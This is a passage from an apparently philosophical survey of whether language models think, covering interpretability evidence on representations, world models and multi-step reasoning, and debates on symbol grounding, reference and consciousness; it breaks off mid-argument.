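Another failure, the "reversal curse", looks more damaging. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, mention that a model that learns from its training text that A is B often fails to learn that B is A. This is a strange gap for a systematic thinker, but it may be a failure of recall rather than an inability to think that B is A. A student who can translate *chien* into English may not remember the French for "dog", though she can still think about dogs.

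### What makes an internal state a representation

Engineers often call any pattern of activity in a network a representation if it correlates with some feature of the input. Philosophers usually require more. Millière and Buckner's two main conditions are that the state must carry information about what it represents and that the system must use that information. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but they don't represent its age to the tree, because the tree doesn't use that information.

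Grammar is a simple test case. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Researchers can look for information about the subject's number by training a probe, a simple program, to tell singular from plural using only the network's internal activity. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activity contains the information. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers alter the activity and watch the output. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 study in which erasing this information made a model worse at matching verbs to subjects.

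A representation must also be able to be wrong. Flies cause a certain neural state in frogs, but bees sometimes cause it too. If the state represented whatever causes it, it would represent "fly or bee" and could never be mistaken. Many philosophers therefore say that a state represents what it has the function of detecting. In frogs, natural selection could supply the function, since detecting flies helped the frog's ancestors eat. In a language model, training could supply it, because training keeps the internal states that help reduce errors. Goldstein and Levinstein note that mutations are random while training adjusts weights in a chosen direction, but they don't think this difference matters.

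Researchers can also test whether a misrepresentation caused a model's error. If the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, they can check whether a probe of the model's internal activity classifies the subject as plural. They can then change that activity so that the probe classifies the subject as singular. If the model now writes the correct verb, the misrepresentation probably caused the error.

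These conditions are not enough for thought, since even the sensor in a thermostat meets them. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of their conditions to some degree. So requiring a thinker to have representations excludes little unless we also specify how those representations are organised or what the system does with them.

### Othello-GPT and world models

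One such addition is a world model, an internal structure that mirrors how things in some domain are related and that the system uses to produce its outputs. The best-known evidence for world models comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over any opposing discs they trap. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". The training data didn't include the rules or a description of the board, yet the model nearly always produced legal moves. Every game begins with one of four moves, and in one experiment the researchers removed all games with one of these openings from the training data. Othello-GPT did equally well on games with the missing opening, so it can't have been recalling games from its training data.

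Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, the network might merely have stored the list of moves, while the probes learned the rules and computed the board from that list. The researchers therefore edited the network's activity so that the probes classified a square as a different colour. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for positions that no real game could reach, which could not have been in Othello-GPT's training data.

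Later researchers found that the network keeps track of the game with thousands of local rules, some of which conflict, rather than a single compact procedure. Together, the rules usually give the right result. Vafa and colleagues (2024) similarly found, in other tests including one on city maps, that networks performed well although their underlying models were incoherent. The result of the editing experiment still holds, since changing the stored board changed the moves. But these findings suggest that the network's knowledge of Othello is much less unified than the phrase "world model" implies.

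Some cognitive scientists also require that a system can use its world model to try out possible futures before it acts. Millière and Buckner say there is no evidence that Othello-GPT does this. This is unsurprising, because it was trained only to continue lists of moves, not to win.

The evidence about models trained on ordinary text is less clear. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a study of Meta's Llama 2 in which simple probes could read off where cities and landmarks are and when events happened. This shows that the model contains the information, but doesn't by itself show that the model uses it as a map. In another study, researchers showed GPT-3 grids of zeros with a single 1 and told it which grids had the 1 in the north or east. It could then recognise south and west, even when they had rotated all the directions. A model that had only memorised descriptions of ordinary grids should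 have failed on the rotated ones.

### Steps that work for any content

Nicholas Shea distinguishes computations that depend on particular contents from those that apply to any content. A memorised completion, such as "cat" after "Curiosity killed the", depends on particular words, whereas a rule of logic applies to any subject. Shea's distinction is broader than rule-based accounts of inference because it doesn't require sentence-like representations or rules of logic.

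Training can lead a network from one kind of computation to the other. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on modular addition, which is how we add hours on a clock: five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. At first the network memorised its training examples, getting all of them right and most new sums wrong. Around 10,000 passes through the data later, it also got new sums right. By examining its internal activity, the researchers found that it was turning numbers into angles and adding them. On a clock, 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°, which makes 420°, or one full turn and 60°, and 60° is 2. The network could do this by multiplying and adding, because

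cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

Once it had this method, it dropped the memorised answers. The method works for any pair of numbers, though of course only for numbers.

A study by Wu and colleagues (2025) comes closer to what Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. Wu's team trained a transformer to read simple programs and report the value of a variable. In a program such as "a = 7; x = 4; b = a; c = b", finding the value of c means following the chain back from c to b to a. Early in training the network relied on shortcuts, but it later developed a general method that works whatever the letters and numbers are. In this method, attention passes information from one position to another along the chain, which the team confirmed by intervening on the network. Millière and Buckner call this method a clear case of computation that doesn't depend on content, but leave open whether it amounts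 to a logical inference over sentence-like representations.

The variable study shows that a transformer can learn such a method from data, but not that models trained on ordinary text do. Millière and Buckner cite two relevant studies. In one, language models kept track of who has what by adding matching vectors. If Anna lives in Rome and Ben in Oslo, a model might mark "Anna" and "Rome" with one vector and "Ben" and "Oslo" with another. In the other, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that language models can form a general circuit for syllogisms, but that world knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it, particularly when the logical conclusion is false. For example, "All birds can fly" and "Penguins are birds" imply that penguins can fly, but a model also has plenty of information that they can't. On this evidence, a wrong answer to such a problem doesn't show that the model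 lacks the rule.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for an unspoken reasoning step in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or memorised a similar sentence.

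A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers built a substitute network with 30 million "features", which are easier to match with concepts. They traced how these features influenced one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these, together with features for "capital", led to "Austin". A shortcut around this chain also contributed to the answer.

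To check that the original model worked this way, the researchers changed its activity directly. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and activated California features recorded from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A single memorised link from the whole sentence to "Austin" can't explain these results.

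The model may simply be doing one lookup after another, since it has surely memorised the capitals. A machine with one table of cities and states and another of states and capitals would also answer "Sacramento" if someone changed "Texas" to "California" between the two lookups. But that machine would still be very different from Block's, because it could answer questions that nobody had stored as a whole. Lindsey and colleagues also found that replacing Texas with something other than an American state sometimes required a stronger intervention. The second step works on unfamiliar inputs, though less readily than a perfectly general rule would.

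The researchers chose examples that had worked, and say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the texts they tried. Later work has extended the result on capitals. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced 50 questions of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B, using the model's own neurons instead of a substitute network. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports that an automated search found the middle step in 97 of 100 questions, split evenly between American states and countries. Suppressing the middle step made the correct answer less likely, and doubling the step's strength made that answer more likely.

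A middle step can matter without doing all the work. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats a model's answer as a mixture of step-by-step reasoning and direct recall. For the Dallas question this gives

P(Austin) ≈ P(steps) × P(Texas | Dallas) × P(Austin | Texas) + P(recall) × P(Austin | recall).

If each of the two steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the step-by-step route gives "Austin" about 90 per cent of the time. If direct recall also succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the model will be right about 90 per cent of the time whatever mix of the two it uses. We therefore can't work out that mix from the model's score, and have to look inside the model or intervene on it.

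### Experiments on newer models

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study mainly of its Claude 4.5 models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers found the pattern of activity that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to output that word now or later. They could then detect active patterns for words the model had not output, and replace one pattern with another. When the model is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" becomes active before the model answers "8". When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6".

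They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, choosing the replacements at random from the same category. The answer changed as predicted in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the numbers. The two swaps should take effect at the same depth if the pattern for "spider" already contained some of the pattern for "8" and swapping the animals therefore changed the answer directly. When the researchers gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the patterns for 21, 42 and 49 rose to the top in that order.

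The same study tested something close to systematicity. If a model uses one representation of France for many purposes, replacing it with China's should change the answers to questions about the capital, the language and the continent together, and it did. But over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps produced the expected answer only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. In a classical symbolic machine, replacing one symbol with another should work every time. The failures may mean that these models are only partly systematic, or the method may not have found the patterns the models use for small numbers.

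The researchers also removed the most active of these patterns. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but its multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero. So these patterns matter much more for linking one step to another than for producing fluent sentences.

Language models also provide better evidence of planning than Othello-GPT does. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyme. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the second line, which ended with "rabbit". They found such features in about half the poems they examined. In the 2026 study, swapping a planned "fight" for "light" also changed an earlier word, so that "coming fight" became "morning light". The earlier word evidently depended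 on the planned rhyme.

Anthropic's earlier summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, uses the phrase "language of thought" for a space of concepts that Claude shares between languages. In the 2026 study, replacing English "big" with "long" inside the model changed its answer to a question in Chinese from the word for "big" to the word for "long". This is good evidence of shared concepts, but Fodor's language of thought hypothesis also requires rules for combining them. The studies of variables and of who has what are closer to that hypothesis.

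### The view that models only reproduce regularities

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that the usual definitions of reasoning, such as thinking about something logically and systematically, don't fit what transformers compute. Højer describes a language model as a Markov kernel κ, where κ(· | x) stands for its next-token probabilities after the text *x*. On this description, apparent logic is only a regularity in κ. For example, changing the names in a logic puzzle shouldn't affect the answer. If *t* is a change of this sort, a consistent model should satisfy

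V(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε,

where V measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and ε is small. If new names lower the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.6 and raise that of "no" from 0.1 to 0.4, the distance is 0.3. Training rewards a model for matching its data and does nothing to guarantee a small ε. Højer concludes that such models match statistical patterns and don't genuinely reason.

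The description is correct but doesn't support this conclusion, because it specifies which outputs follow which inputs, not how the system gets from one to the other. A theorem-proving program that runs on a finite computer also has a kernel of this kind, yet it applies rules of logic. Højer replies, in effect, that a transformer, however complex, is still a model trained to give the most likely next token, which repeats the redescription fallacy. Højer also says it is not known whether language models can, even in principle, enforce any logical structure. This is hard to maintain for transformers in general, since one in the variable study learned a general method from data alone. Højer's claim that nothing guarantees consistency is better supported, but a reasoner can follow rules without being guaranteed to follow them every time.

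### Whether looking inside can settle the matter

Cappelen and Dever doubt the value of such research for a different reason. They think Claude reasons, but they argue that finding a mechanism inside it is neither necessary nor sufficient to show this. In one of their examples, the problem is to count the possible outcomes of a four-person race in which exactly two runners tie. There are 6 possible pairs, and each pair can finish in 3! = 6 orders with the other two runners, which gives 36 outcomes. If Claude just answers "36", a sceptic will ask where the reasoning took place, since only arithmetic seems to happen inside Claude.

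Cappelen and Dever reply that someone can follow rules without running through them in her head. They imagine a speaker whose brain has a "Chomsky module" that contains all the rules of grammar but is too slow for conversation. She usually builds sentences from remembered phrases and shortcuts, and the module occasionally checks the results and corrects the shortcuts. A scientist who watched her brain while she spoke would find only shortcuts, but Cappelen and Dever think she is following the rules of grammar. They add that the module could be something outside her head, such as a linguist who corrects her or the whole community of speakers. In the same way, Claude might follow a rule of logic that nobody can find inside it.

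This may be right about grammar, but it counts too much as reasoning. A parrot could learn the right answers to ten logic problems if a logician corrected it often enough, and its answers would then conform to the rules because the logician knew them. Cappelen and Dever themselves say that giving memorised answers is not reasoning, so they need to explain how a set of well-trained shortcuts differs from a set of memorised answers. The obvious difference is that shortcuts also work in new cases, and whether a model has such shortcuts depends partly on what happens inside it.

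Cappelen and Dever's argument that a mechanism isn't sufficient starts from image recognition. Researchers find the picture that most strongly activates some part of a network, see that it looks like a dog's snout, and conclude that this part detects snouts. Cappelen and Dever object that the picture is only an arrangement of pixels, and that we are the ones who call it a snout. If a group of neurons in the shape of Argentina fired whenever you thought of Aristotle, you wouldn't be representing Argentina.

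The objection works against anyone who relies only on what activates a part of a network, but it is less effective against the swapping experiments. Changing the shape of the neurons in your head wouldn't change what you said about South America, whereas activating the California features made the model answer with the capital of California. The rest of the network used those features as information about California, regardless of how researchers labelled them. Still, the experiment doesn't show whether the features represent California itself or only the way people write about it. Cappelen and Dever say that deciding this requires a theory of what gives an internal state its content. They also accept that such findings could support conclusions about thought when combined with further philosophical argument.

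Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions drawn from the main theories of representation: their internal states carry information, cause behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from some process of selection. They conclude that there is strong evidence that the models represent the world. But they leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires, because these states must also guide action in a stable way. If a slight change in the wording of a question produces a very different answer, it is hard to say what the model believes. They consider the reply that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs.

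Other evidence favours caution about attributing beliefs to models. Some researchers have trained probes to tell whether a model internally represents a statement as true. Millière and Buckner report that such probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements they were trained on. The probes had apparently detected a feature that often accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the sort found on Wikipedia.

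However, thinking may not require stable beliefs, since Chalmers's minimal notion of it requires only judgements. Goldstein and Levinstein think a model's activity contains temporary representations, which can change in response to evidence even though its weights stay fixed. A temporary representation that Dallas is in Texas, which the model uses to find the state's capital, is at least a good candidate for a judgement.

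### Whether people meet the strict standard

Under the strictest version of the requirement, a thinker must apply rules the same way whatever the subject, but people often don't. Many will accept "All roses are plants, and some plants have thorns, so some roses have thorns", because the conclusion is true, although it doesn't follow. In a test by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see four cards marked E, K, 4 and 7, and must choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is E and 7, but many choose E and 4. When the same logical problem uses the rule that only adults may drink beer, people readily see that they should check the beer drinker and the teenager.

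Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which Lampinen and colleagues (2024) gave language models logic problems. The models, like people, did better when the logical answer agreed with common knowledge, and they were less confident about the problems on which people took longer. This resembles the finding that world knowledge can override a model's syllogism circuit. Shea suggests that human concepts also support both processes that follow general rules and processes that rely on links between particular contents. If so, a system can still count as a thinker even if such links sometimes override its rules.

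Productivity has limits in people too. "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" is grammatical, but most readers can't follow it without pencil and paper. Fodor and Pylyshyn's supporters can reply that people have an underlying competence that limited memory prevents them from using, and that people see the structure once someone explains it. The defence is reasonable, but it applies equally to a model when there is independent evidence of the competence, such as a circuit that applies the rule unless something overrides it.

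Neuroscientists might discover that people also handle logic with thousands of local rules, as Othello-GPT handles its board. Fodor and Pylyshyn's theory of the mind would then be false, but we would hardly conclude that nobody had ever thought. This suggests that their theory describes how people think rather than what thinking requires.

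## Senses, bodies and the meaning of words

The experiments on Claude left open whether its features for California stand for California itself. Many critics think that a system that has only ever read text can't think about California, or about anything else. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, puts their argument in three lines:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
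2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

Critics usually defend premise 2 by appealing to meaning. They hold that a symbol means something only if it is connected to what it stands for, and that this connection, which they call grounding, has to come through the senses.

### The dictionary and the octopus

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. You would look up unfamiliar characters, find only more of them, and never learn what any of them meant. Scholars have deciphered ancient scripts in a similar way, but Harnad says they could do so only because they already had a language and knew about the world. He thinks that nobody could learn a first language this way, and that a computer that only manipulates symbols is in the same position.

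Harnad's solution is to connect a basic stock of words to the senses. A child who sees many horses learns which features distinguish them from donkeys, and can then apply the word "horse" to new ones. Once she also knows the word "stripes", she can learn from words alone that a zebra looks like a horse with stripes. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) makes the general point that a reader can escape the circle of dictionary definitions once enough of the defining words have a meaning from elsewhere. So even on Harnad's view, people could learn most words from text.

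As Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Harnad was writing about programs that apply explicit rules to symbols. He hoped that neural networks would be part of the solution, but the networks he had in mind would learn from sensory input, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. A network trained only on text has no such input, so his problem still applies to it.

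The dictionary may be a poor comparison, though, because ordinary text contains much more than definitions. Chalmers observes that language models learn to translate well between two languages from separate texts in each, without seeing any translations. They can do this because words like those for "dog" and "bone" occur in similar patterns in both languages. This shows that patterns of use carry a lot of information, but it doesn't solve Harnad's problem, since someone could match the words of two languages perfectly without knowing what any of them meant.

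Bender and Koller applied similar reasoning to language models in 2020. They use "form" for the marks, sounds or bytes of a text, and "meaning" for the relation between form and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to communicate. In their example, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is so good at statistics that it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, but then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what "bear" and "stick" refer to, so it can't help. Bender and Koller conclude that a system can't learn meaning from form alone.

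As a prediction about what such systems can do, the octopus story has not held up, since current models give sensible advice about bears and sticks. The octopus had read only one pair of people's messages, whereas a language model's training text includes many accounts of bear attacks. Bender and Koller's defenders can say that a model might give good advice without knowing what "bear" means. That is possible, but the story used the octopus's bad advice as evidence of its ignorance. If good advice doesn't count as evidence of knowledge, the defenders need another argument that models lack it.

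### A thinker without senses

Premise 2 has to cover every possible thinker, since a claim about people alone would not apply to machines. Thomas Aquinas, for example, held that nothing gets into the human intellect except through the senses, but he also believed that angels think without senses. Chalmers states the thesis as the claim that, necessarily, anyone who thinks at a given time was able to sense then or earlier. This allows for a person who keeps thinking after losing her senses. He also counts almost anything as sensing, including input from outside, sensory experience and picture-like representation, which makes premise 2 as easy to defend as possible.

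To refute premise 2, Chalmers only has to show that there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had any senses or even mental images. The classic example comes from the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created fully formed and floating in empty space, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they don't touch. The man can't perceive anything, including his own body, but Avicenna thought he would still be sure that he exists.

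The floating man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he has senses that he isn't using. Chalmers therefore turns to an imaginary AI system with no inputs at all, which thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, and eventually it proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Euclid's proof would do. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add 1:

N = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ + 1.

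Dividing N by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so N must have a prime factor that isn't on the list. Therefore, no finite list can contain all the primes. None of these steps depends on how anything looks, sounds or feels.

An empiricist may object that people learn about numbers by counting things they can see or touch. Chalmers accepts that a person born without any senses would very probably never learn to think. Helen Keller is no exception, because she could touch, smell and taste, and she wasn't born deaf and blind. But we can't infer what having the concept of two consists in from how people acquire it. A machine might acquire it in another way.

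Chalmers argues that whatever we can conceive of without contradiction is possible, unless we have a specific reason to think otherwise. A discovery about what something is can give us such a reason, as the example of water without hydrogen showed. So he looks for theories on which thinking turns out to involve the senses.

### All concepts or only some

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz think that all human concepts consist partly of sensory representations. This is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". Chalmers reports that most researchers now think people use both sensory and abstract representations, and that the evidence for abstract ones is strongest in fields such as mathematics. Even Barsalou accepts that an AI system might have concepts with no sensory basis.

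Other philosophers tie thought to a thinker's surroundings. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but is a different compound, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people there who said "water" were talking about XYZ and people here were talking about H₂O, even if both groups had the same beliefs about their liquid. Thinking about water therefore seems to require some connection to water. But nobody has described a convincing Twin Earth for "two" or "and". Similarly, Chalmers thinks the arguments that tie thought to the body or to tools such as notebooks make it plausible that some thinking depends on these things, but not that all thinking does.

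If only some concepts depend on the senses, it follows only that language models lack those concepts. To conclude that the models don't think at all, a critic has to show that every possible thought either contains a sense-based concept or depends on having some. The second claim is more promising. Someone could argue, for example, that nobody could have the concept of a cause without having perceived one thing push another. That may be true of causes, but a single thought about numbers by a thinker without senses would make premise 2 false, and it is hard to see what perception would add to Euclid's proof.

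### What such a thinker would miss

Chalmers thinks that a pure thinker could have the concepts of logic, number, cause, law, object, truth, thinking and itself. It could think "I think, therefore I am". It could also speculate about the outside world, for instance that something causes its thoughts or that another thinker exists. But it couldn't fully possess the concepts of red, loud or painful, and perhaps not those of walking or dancing. It couldn't think about Barack Obama, because nothing would connect it to him. It could grasp the mathematics of space, but perhaps not space as we see it.

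Unlike Chalmers's first imaginary being, language models receive text, so he describes a second, which can converse but has no senses beyond language. If people tell it that Obama comes from Hawaii and became president in 2009, it can begin to think about him, much as most of us did by reading the news. But it would only partly understand the word "red". Chalmers compares it to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She can use the word "red" correctly without knowing what it is like to see red.

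Language models can learn a surprising amount about colour from text alone. Chalmers cites research by Ellie Pavlick and others suggesting that models trained only on text arrange colours internally in nearly the same pattern as models that also learn from images. Orange might lie between red and yellow, for example. The pattern captures how the colours are related but not how they look. Someone blind from birth may be in a similar position, and we wouldn't say that she can't think, or even that she can't think about colours.

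### From questions about trains to a map

Chalmers uses the New York subway to show how a system could learn about the world from text. Suppose a model has read a huge number of questions and answers about getting from one station to another. According to these answers, Prince Street is one stop downtown from 8th Street, Canal Street is two and City Hall is three. If we put 8th Street at position 0, Prince Street is at 1, Canal Street at 2 and City Hall at 3. We can then work out that Prince Street is 3 − 1 = 2 stops uptown from City Hall, even though the text may never have included that trip.

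Each new answer tests the arrangement or extends it, and a station on two lines shows where they meet. A network of 400 stations has 400 × 399 = 159,600 possible trips, so a model that has to predict the answers would do better to learn the map than to memorise every trip.

According to Chalmers, a language model could infer from such text both a world model and a meaning model, which links words to the things in the world model. "City Hall" might denote whatever is at position 3, and "is a station" might denote a property that everything on the map shares. A sentence *F(t)*, made of a predicate *F* and a term *t*, is true if and only if the thing *t* denotes has the property *F* denotes.

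Someone might object that the same structure fits many things, since four beads on a string are arranged just like these four stations. Chalmers accepts that text doesn't entail its meaning, but he argues that it can be evidence of its meaning, just as our experiences are evidence of an external world without entailing that there is one. More text also rules out more alternatives. For example, beads no longer fit once the model reads that people wait on platforms and complain about delays.

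This seems a good answer to the claim that nobody could learn meaning from form even in principle. But it concerns what a capable enough learner could infer, and actual models may fall short, as the networks with incoherent city maps did. Even a perfect structural description of New York would also fit an exact duplicate on another planet, so something else has to make the words refer to New York and not the duplicate.

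### Borrowed reference

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a word's history can connect it to what it refers to. In their example, Luke has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" and texts the news to a friend. Kurt Gödel actually proved this, so almost everything Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Yet Luke has said something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, because he took the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they wouldn't have said anything about anyone, because their marks would have no such history.

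People often borrow reference in this way. Many can't tell an elm from a beech, but when they say "elm" they still mean elms, because they rely on experts to know the difference. So a speaker can refer to a thing without having encountered it or knowing much about it. The people who wrote a model's training text used "Peano" to refer to Peano, so perhaps the model's word refers to him too. Mandelkern and Linzen think this depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers. They find the usual reasons for denying that it does unconvincing, but they don't claim to have proved that the model's word refers to Peano.

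They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano. Most people would say that he refers to Peano, so isolation doesn't seem to prevent reference. But Izzy has a human brain, and we naturally assume that he wants to get out, so a critic can agree that he refers to Peano and still say that a language model lacks something he has.

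Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think that what models lack is intentions:

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions.
2. Language models have no such intentions.
3. So the outputs of language models are meaningless.

To support premise 1, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think she has still said something false, because she meant the animal. They add that borrowing a name also requires an intention. As Saul Kripke pointed out, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor when she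 uses it for her pet.

Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be undemanding, since small children refer to things without having thought about language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the intention can be implicit, but they deny that models have even implicit intentions, partly because, they say, a model represents "bat" by the same vector whether the word means the animal or the equipment. The vector is the same only at the start of processing, before attention brings in the surrounding words. Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that models generally distinguish the senses of a word.

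Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of Sita, who is asked how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She understands the names, remembers where the F train goes and says what she believes. A model, they say, only calculates which tokens are likely to follow and has no memories of Jackson Heights. But a model could calculate the likely tokens by using a stored map, much as Claude used a stored link between Dallas and Texas. A stored map wouldn't amount to an intention to tell anyone the way, but it would mean that the model's memory holds more than facts about tokens.

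Stone and Stojnić reject premise 1 instead. In their view, words keep their ordinary meaning as long as the process that selects them has the right historical connection to other people's use of them. If someone wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue, her sentence is false, not meaningless, although she never intended to use that word. The aardvark just has a new name with the same spelling. They compare chatbots to a chess program, whose moves are real chess moves even though it has no intention of following the rules.

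Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that slips of the tongue keep their meaning only because the speaker usually intends what she says. So slips show that a speaker needn't intend to use every particular word for her words to have meaning, but they don't show that a system with no intentions at all could produce meaningful words.

Neither side's view of meaning settles whether the models think. An encyclopedia contains words that refer to things, but it doesn't think. Hattiangadi and Schoubye already deny in premise 2 that models have the relevant mental states, so critics can't use their conclusion as independent evidence against thought. If a model does think, inherited reference could allow its thoughts to be about Peano or California even though it has never perceived either.

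### Grounding without a body

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) defend a position between the two camps. They define grounding as whatever gives symbols a consistent connection to a reality outside them, and embodiment as presence in physical space. They count an agent as intelligent if it has motivation, can predict signals, understands causes and learns from experience.

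Ma and Narayanan think prediction needs no grounding, and cite the success of language models as proof. They argue that the other three abilities do need it. An agent with a goal has to rank some situations above others, and correlations between symbols don't provide a ranking. To understand causes, an agent has to act and observe what changes. To learn from experience, it needs feedback about which of its actions worked. But they argue that a digital environment can provide all of this. Programs without bodies have learned by trial and error to play chess and Go better than any human.

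They then imagine a language model that runs on a server, keeps notes in files, writes its own tools and uses the internet. It has to earn a set amount of money by a deadline. It might sell corrections to other people's code, compare its earnings from each kind of work and do more of what pays best. It can ask a person to carry out specific instructions, but all the ideas must be its own. Such an agent would have much more contact with the world than a model that only continues text, because a customer can refuse to pay and a program can crash.

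The case against requiring a body is strong. If these four abilities are enough for intelligence and none of them needs a body, then intelligence doesn't need one. Ma and Narayanan concede that a body may be the only practical way to learn intuitively how physical objects behave, but deny that intelligence requires this. Their case for requiring grounding is weaker when applied to thought, because it concerns agents that pursue goals in some environment. A thinker that only worked on prime numbers would have no environment to act in, but it would still be thinking.

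### Cameras and robots

Many current models accept images and sound as well as text, and some control robots. If having a sense only requires input from the world, premise 1 is false of these models, and arguably of text-only models too. If it also requires experience, we can't judge premise 1 without knowing whether the models are conscious.

If thought depended on the senses, we might expect models trained on images to reason much better than models trained only on text. Chalmers (2023) says in *Do Language Models Require Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* that people expected this before large language models appeared. But when OpenAI's GPT-4 took standardised tests such as law exams, a text-only version usually did about as well as one that had also learned from images. Chalmers regards such results as some evidence against the view that thought requires sensation. A critic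 could reply that neither version was thinking, but that would mean that adding images to the training wasn't enough to produce thought.

The line between reading and seeing is also less clear in a model than in a person. A digital picture is a list of numbers, in which (255, 0, 0), for example, stands for a pure red dot. Someone could type that list into a text-only model. In people, reading the list and looking at the picture are completely different processes, but a model may handle the two in similar ways. Chalmers is tentatively inclined to say that a text-only model has a kind of sensing if it handles such lists well.

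The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI systems lacked the know-how that people have through their bodies, such as how to ride a bicycle. A text-only model can at best know what people have written about cycling, but a model that controls a robot body might learn to ride. Chalmers reports that developers need surprisingly little extra training to adapt a text model to physical action, which suggests that text already supplies much of the background knowledge.

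It is still hard to see how a camera or a robot arm could determine whether a model thinks about other subjects. Suppose a text-only model writes out Euclid's proof. Its developers then attach a camera, and the model writes the same proof again by the same internal steps. Anyone who accepts premise 2 and doesn't count reading text as sensing has to say that the model wasn't thinking the first time but may have been the second, although the camera contributed nothing to the proof.

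## Consciousness, goals and meaning of one's own

A model can write out Euclid's proof, but as far as anyone can tell, it isn't aware of the proof, doesn't mean anything of its own by it and doesn't care whether it is right. Some philosophers conclude that the model isn't thinking. Consciousness and goals also bear on whether we could harm a system or blame it, and people often confuse these questions with the question of whether it thinks. A newborn baby can suffer, which is enough to make hurting her wrong, whether or not she can think. So even a good argument that models can't suffer wouldn't show that they can't think.

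### The case that thoughts must be conscious

A mental state is conscious, in the sense that matters here, if there is something it is like to be in it, such as the state of tasting coffee. Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, accepts that many mental states are unconscious at a given moment. But he argues that any state that is really about something must be accessible to consciousness in principle. He calls this the connection principle. Your belief that Paris is in France meets this condition even while you sleep, because you can call it to mind when you wake.

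Searle starts from the fact that we always think of a thing in some particular way. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but not that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man. In Searle's terms, the two thoughts have different "aspectual shapes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) gives a simplified version of his argument:

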